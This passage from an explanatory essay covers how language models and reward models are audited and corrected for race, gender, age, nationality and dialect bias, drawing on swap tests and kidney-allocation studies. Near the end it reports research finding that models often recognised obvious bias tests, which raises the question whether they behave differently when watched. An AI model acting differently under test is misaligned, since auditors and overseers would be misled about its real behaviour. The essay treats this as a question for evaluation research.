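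Measuring a gap accurately doesn't show whether it is justified, even if the gap is large. One interviewee gave the example of Black applicants having lower average credit scores than white applicants, and said a lender could defend the resulting gap by pointing to higher observed default rates. Someone else might answer that past discrimination helped cause those defaults and that the lender should not pass on its effects. More data can show how well the scores predict repayment, but not who should bear the effects of that history. A hospital has even less basis for a decision if its value model gives Black patients lower priority because more of them have some other illness. The auditor can calculate how much of the gap comes from that illness, but the hospital must decide whether the illness should affect priority.

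## Language models: auditing and correcting values learned from feedback

Bank reviewers can check a lending model's inputs against a list of forbidden features. No such list exists for the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly on people's judgments of whole answers, and in ordinary text a person's race may show only in a name or a dialect. An analyst has no weight on race to read or delete, so they have to infer race's influence from the model's answers.

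### How feedback becomes a score

Developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain that these scores typically follow the Bradley-Terry model, which looks like this when the scores are logarithms:

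P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

If answer a scores 1 point higher than answer b, the predicted chance that people prefer a is 73%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model is a value model, like the one fitted to choices between kidney patients. But unlike the kidney model, which had three weights, a reward model has billions of parameters, none of which represents race alone.

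### Changing only the person's group

In a swap test, an auditor changes a person's group, leaves everything else the same, and compares the model's answers. Joe Collier did this with one applicant at St George's. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did it on a large scale with Claude 2.0, made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve an organ transplant, a mortgage or parole. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Asking each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 versions.

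They measured how much each trait changed the log-odds of a "yes", compared with a white man of 60. A change of 0 means no discrimination, and a change of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and it disfavoured people over 60. Race and gender had much smaller effects when only a name indicated them, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

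Auditors can easily change more than they intend. A new name may suggest a different social class, or may alter the model's answer for no obvious reason. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, separates some of these effects. One version changes the patient's gender but keeps the name, describing Keisha as a 59-year-old man. Another keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If the second change alters as many answers as the first, the auditor has little evidence that gender made the difference.

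Answers can also change by chance. If a model calls the same patient urgent in 80% of repeated requests, two identical requests will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of five commercial models in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of urgency ratings. Auditors need to know how often identical requests disagree to interpret such figures. The paper also describes an audit in which age, substance use and homelessness led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not.

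A larger test of newer models found very little effect of race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and only names indicated race and gender. The models rated one person, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to be significant after the correction. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings.

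Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some rankings to check how small a difference they could detect. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, so it could have missed small differences in the treatment of emergency patients.

One of their extra tests also shows how a swap test can go wrong. It first found an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black-associated names, but those names happened to be attached to weaker applications in that part of the data. When the researchers compared the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01.

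### Choices between lives

A model may treat two applicants equally and still favour one group when it has to choose who lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and answer only "A" or "B". Some outcomes involved different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve:

value of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

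Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to calculate an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that the model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. The researchers note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. People's statements also differed from their choices in the surveys about transplants and self-driving cars.

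A rate of ten to one doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is:

rate = e^(difference in b / a)

The exchange rate is ten to one when the difference in b is 2.3 and a is 1, and also when the difference is 0.46 and a is 0.2. If the random variation in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the model would save one Japanese person over one American about 99% of the time in the first case, but only 68% of the time in the second. A mild national preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives. Even the mild preference would break a rule against using nationality.

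The exchange rates also depend on the task the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the question on its own, and then as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

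The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, since a model that prefers saving a life to owing money will do so in any task. The ranking of lives in different world regions changed more in some models. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's regional rankings in the two tasks that differed most, using a score where 1 means a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.96, but a model from the Chinese Qwen family scored only 0.42. A developer who removed a regional preference from Qwen's answers to the bare question would have to check the other tasks separately.

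### Identity words and dialect in reward models

Auditors can also test a reward model directly, which may reveal a problem before a chatbot learns it. Christian and colleagues asked ten public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Each vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Love" and "freedom" ranked near the top in some models. "Blacks" ranked near the bottom in one model, among words for murder and rape, and "homosexuals" ranked near the bottom in another.

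Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had compared pairs of things, people and ideas. These users ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked the same phrase 6,591st on average. The users were not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores are a side effect of training models to be harmless. These groups appear often in the offensive answers that raters reject, so a reward model may learn to mark down any mention of them. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models rate members of these groups as bad. In one model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. If the score measured hostility, the word should have scored well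 as the worst thing. A chatbot trained on these scores could avoid naming a group even when a patient asks who is most at risk of a disease.

Dialect is harder to search for, because no single word identifies it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream American English. Every model was less accurate at picking the better answer after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. In one example, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but after translation it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

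All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This suggests a strong bias, though some of the gap may come from the translation, since speakers in an earlier study rated the output of one of the translation methods at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without a question, and reward models don't normally score such texts, so neither set establishes how large the bias is.

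A developer could hide dialect from the reward model by first translating everything into mainstream English. That would impose one group's way of speaking on everybody and might lose part of the meaning. But training a chatbot to reply in the user's dialect isn't clearly better. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot less trustworthy when it used their dialect than when it used standard English.

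### Language models choosing kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson and colleagues tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same kinds of patient profiles that researchers had used with people. One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependent family members.

When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. GPT-4o also favoured patients with more dependents, like most people, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. When patients differed in several ways, many models put drinking ahead of age, although people on average did the reverse.

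The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.24% and 6.19% of a model's answers. This uniformity can give an excluded feature more influence over decisions. If 60% of people would choose the younger of two patients, the older one would still have a 40% chance with a group of human decision-makers, but no chance with a model that always returned the majority's choice.

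In another experiment, the models often did not let a patient's family or drinking habits outweigh a record of serious crimes, even where people would. A hospital worried that criminal records reflect biased policing could therefore find that those records influence a language model's choices more than the public's.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means that they trained them further on a particular set of examples. They used 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested the models on other choices by the same people:

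| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% |
| Decision tree, trained only on these choices | – | 77.6% |

Training a model to match people's judgments also trains it to match how they treat age and drinking. Before fine-tuning, the four models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards they chose that patient about as often. The American Medical Association's code rejects a patient's contribution to illness as a ground for allocation, so by that standard the models got worse as they became more accurate. Scoring models by their distance from the Moral Machine's results had the same problem. For a choice based on three known features, the decision tree was at least as accurate as the language models, and an analyst can read its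 rules and remove the ones that use drinking.

A later experiment produced almost the opposite result for drinking. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, told 12 models about two patients who needed a kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People had rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models rated it at 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose to allocate it at random and rated allocation by behaviour as unfair. Letting the models reason for longer brought their responsibility ratings closer to people's but, if anything, made them more likely to choose at random.

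Dickerson and colleagues had also offered their models a coin toss, and the models rarely took it. The two studies used different models, so newer models may have learned a different rule. How the case was presented may also matter. Hosseini and colleagues described one patient getting the kidney because of the other's behaviour and asked whether this was fair. The profiles in the earlier study listed drinking as one fact among several, with nothing to suggest that using it might be wrong. A hospital's files would probably look more like those profiles.

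### Changing the feedback or the instructions

A developer could try to remove comparisons in which race or another excluded feature influenced the rater. But raters usually record which answer they prefer without recording why, so the developer has to guess which comparisons to remove.

Removing every comparison that mentions a group is simpler, but it discards useful information. Suppose 100 comparisons include an answer that mentions Muslims, and raters reject that answer 90 times because it is an insult. The reward model can predict their choices better by giving lower scores to answers that contain the word "Muslims". Deleting all 100 comparisons removes this false lesson along with the evidence that insults are bad. It would be better to add harmless answers that mention Muslims and that raters accept as often as similar answers without the word.

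Even perfect feedback might not keep excluded features out of a reward model, because developers build it on a base model that has already learned from a huge collection of text. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base model scored words more alike, even after controlling for their performance on a common test. Some preferences therefore seem to come from the earlier text.

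Written principles let a developer name an excluded feature. Anthropic used this approach, known as constitutional AI, to train Claude models. A language model criticises and rewrites answers using a list of principles, then compares answers using the same list, and its comparisons replace some of the human feedback. The list is easy to read and change. But the model that applies it may have the bias that a principle forbids, and a short principle can leave difficult cases unresolved. For example, "Do not discriminate by age" leaves unclear whether a model may consider how long a patient is likely to live.

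Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They used a language model to simulate the votes of citizens with profiles drawn from the US census, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match them. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change such preferences, but a majority may favour using an excluded feature, as it did with age in the vote on kidney patients. The simulated votes may also reflect the language model's stereotypes about how different groups vote.

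Telling the model not to discriminate requires no training at all. Tamkin and colleagues tested several instructions, and one of the most successful used a simple counterfactual:

1. The user gives Claude the full profile, including race, gender and age.
2. The user says that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic.
3. The user asks Claude to imagine the same profile with those characteristics removed.
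4. Claude makes the decision it would have made about that version.

This reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which is enough to move a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instruction didn't work by making every answer the same. A perfect correlation would have been undesirable because some of the original decisions depended on race or age.

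Stating that discrimination was illegal worked about as well, so the imagined profile may have added little. The imagined profile is also a much weaker counterfactual than the one in counterfactual fairness, because removing "Black" from a patient's file doesn't remove the effects of a late referral. In organ transplant decisions, the instruction bars any use of age, including medical uses that a hospital may want to keep. The instruction also has no effect if the person using the model leaves it out.

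### Erasing a concept inside the model

Another method changes the model's internal representations. While a language model processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Researchers can collect these lists for texts about two groups and look for a direction in which the groups differ on average. If d is that direction, with a length of 1, and x is one of the lists, they can remove the difference by subtracting the part of x that lies along d:

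new x = x − (x · d) × d

If x is (3, 4) and the groups differ only in the first number, then d is (1, 0) and the new list is (0, 4). Once the groups have the same average in every direction, a standard linear model can no longer use these numbers to predict which group a text is about.

A language model isn't linear, however, so it may still recover the information. Suppose the lists for one group are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and those for the other are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in averages to erase. But multiplying the two numbers in each list gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Some kidney survey participants used conditional rules, which caused a similar problem because deleting age's separate weight didn't remove age's influence.

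Erasure can also remove too much. If heavy drinking is more common in one group, the direction that separates the groups will probably contain some information about drinking. Subtracting that direction makes a drinker from that group look less like a drinker, similar to the effect of adjusting criminal records for race in the bail example. An analyst who considers drinking medically relevant might object.

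### Training on swapped cases

A developer can also apply the swap test during training, so that the reward model learns to give the same score when only the group changes. In outline:

1. Take a case that people have judged, such as an answer recommending a transplant for a white patient.
2. Make a copy in which the patient is Black and everything else is the same.
3. Train the reward model to predict people's judgments, but add a penalty whenever the two versions get different scores.

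The quantity that training reduces is then:

error in predicting people's judgments + λ × (score of original − score of copy)²

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty on differences between the versions. Suppose people's judgments alone would produce a gap of 0.6, and the prediction error is the squared distance from that gap. The best compromise is then a gap of 0.6 / (1 + λ). A λ of 1 halves the gap to 0.3, and a λ of 9 reduces it to 0.06. The penalty never removes the gap completely, and in the kidney simulations even tiny differences in score determined who came first.

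Instead of a penalty, the developer can add the swapped copy to the training data with the same human judgment attached. This can remove the direct weight entirely but leave a proxy effect. The imaginary hospital committee from the bail section shows why. It took 10 points from heavy drinkers and 8 from members of a racial group, and most of the drinkers in its files belonged to that group. A simple additive model would learn these weights:

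| Training data | Weight on drinking | Weight on group |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | −10 | −8 |
| Original ratings, group deleted | −14 | 0 |
| Swapped copies added with the same ratings | −14 | 0 |
| Swapped copies rated afresh, then group deleted | −10 | 0 |

In the third row, the original cases and the copies together contain equal numbers of drinkers in and out of the group. But each copy keeps the rating the committee gave when it knew the patient's original group. Drinkers' ratings still include the extra penalty for race, so the model attributes that penalty to drinking. This model would pass a swap test perfectly, because changing the group no longer changes any score.

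The last row avoids the problem because the committee judges each swapped patient separately, which makes the ratings equivalent to a balanced survey. This requires twice as many judgments. With free text, someone also has to check that each swapped version is believable, since changing a name but not the dialect could produce text that no real person would write.

### When a correction goes too far

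Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for Claude 2.0's preference for women and non-white people, neither of which they could test. Training examples meant to counter racism and sexism may have overcorrected, leading the model to favour those groups in general. The people who gave feedback may also have had different preferences from the typical American voter.

Whether this preference is a fault depends partly on the rule a developer wants to follow. Some people think decisions should make up for past injustice, but under a strict rule against using race, a score of +0.5 is as much a violation as −0.5. Tamkin and colleagues leave this choice to companies, governments and other organisations, and offer their instructions as a way to control the result.

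A model can also get an average score of 0 if it favors Black applicants for jobs but disfavors them equally for loans. Scoring each kind of decision separately would reveal this, although each score would be based on fewer cases.

### Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

A model may behave differently if the text makes it obvious that somebody is testing for bias. In some of Vohra and Ravikiran's requests, four candidates had applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. When later asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

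The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties need not mean that a model was hiding a preference. Giving equal applications equal ranks is reasonable whatever the purpose of the request. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other requests by varying the quality of the applications as well as race. The models described only 2% of these requests as bias tests, and the researchers still found no significant effect of race. This result is better evidence about ordinary use than a test with four identical applications.

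This evidence is limited because the requests were short and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. A company might leave it on and add its own long instructions or documents. The answers a model is allowed to give can also affect the results. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit that found no demographic effect, partly because the model could answer "don't know". In another study it describes, removing that option turned "don't know" answers into confident choices that followed stereotypes. A hospital with one kidney to allocate has to choose a patient, so an audit that allows "don't know" could miss bias that appears when the model must choose.

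A hospital could make swap tests more realistic by running them on its own files, with its own instructions and the answer options its staff will see. It could then compare the model's actual recommendations across groups, as lenders do with approvals.
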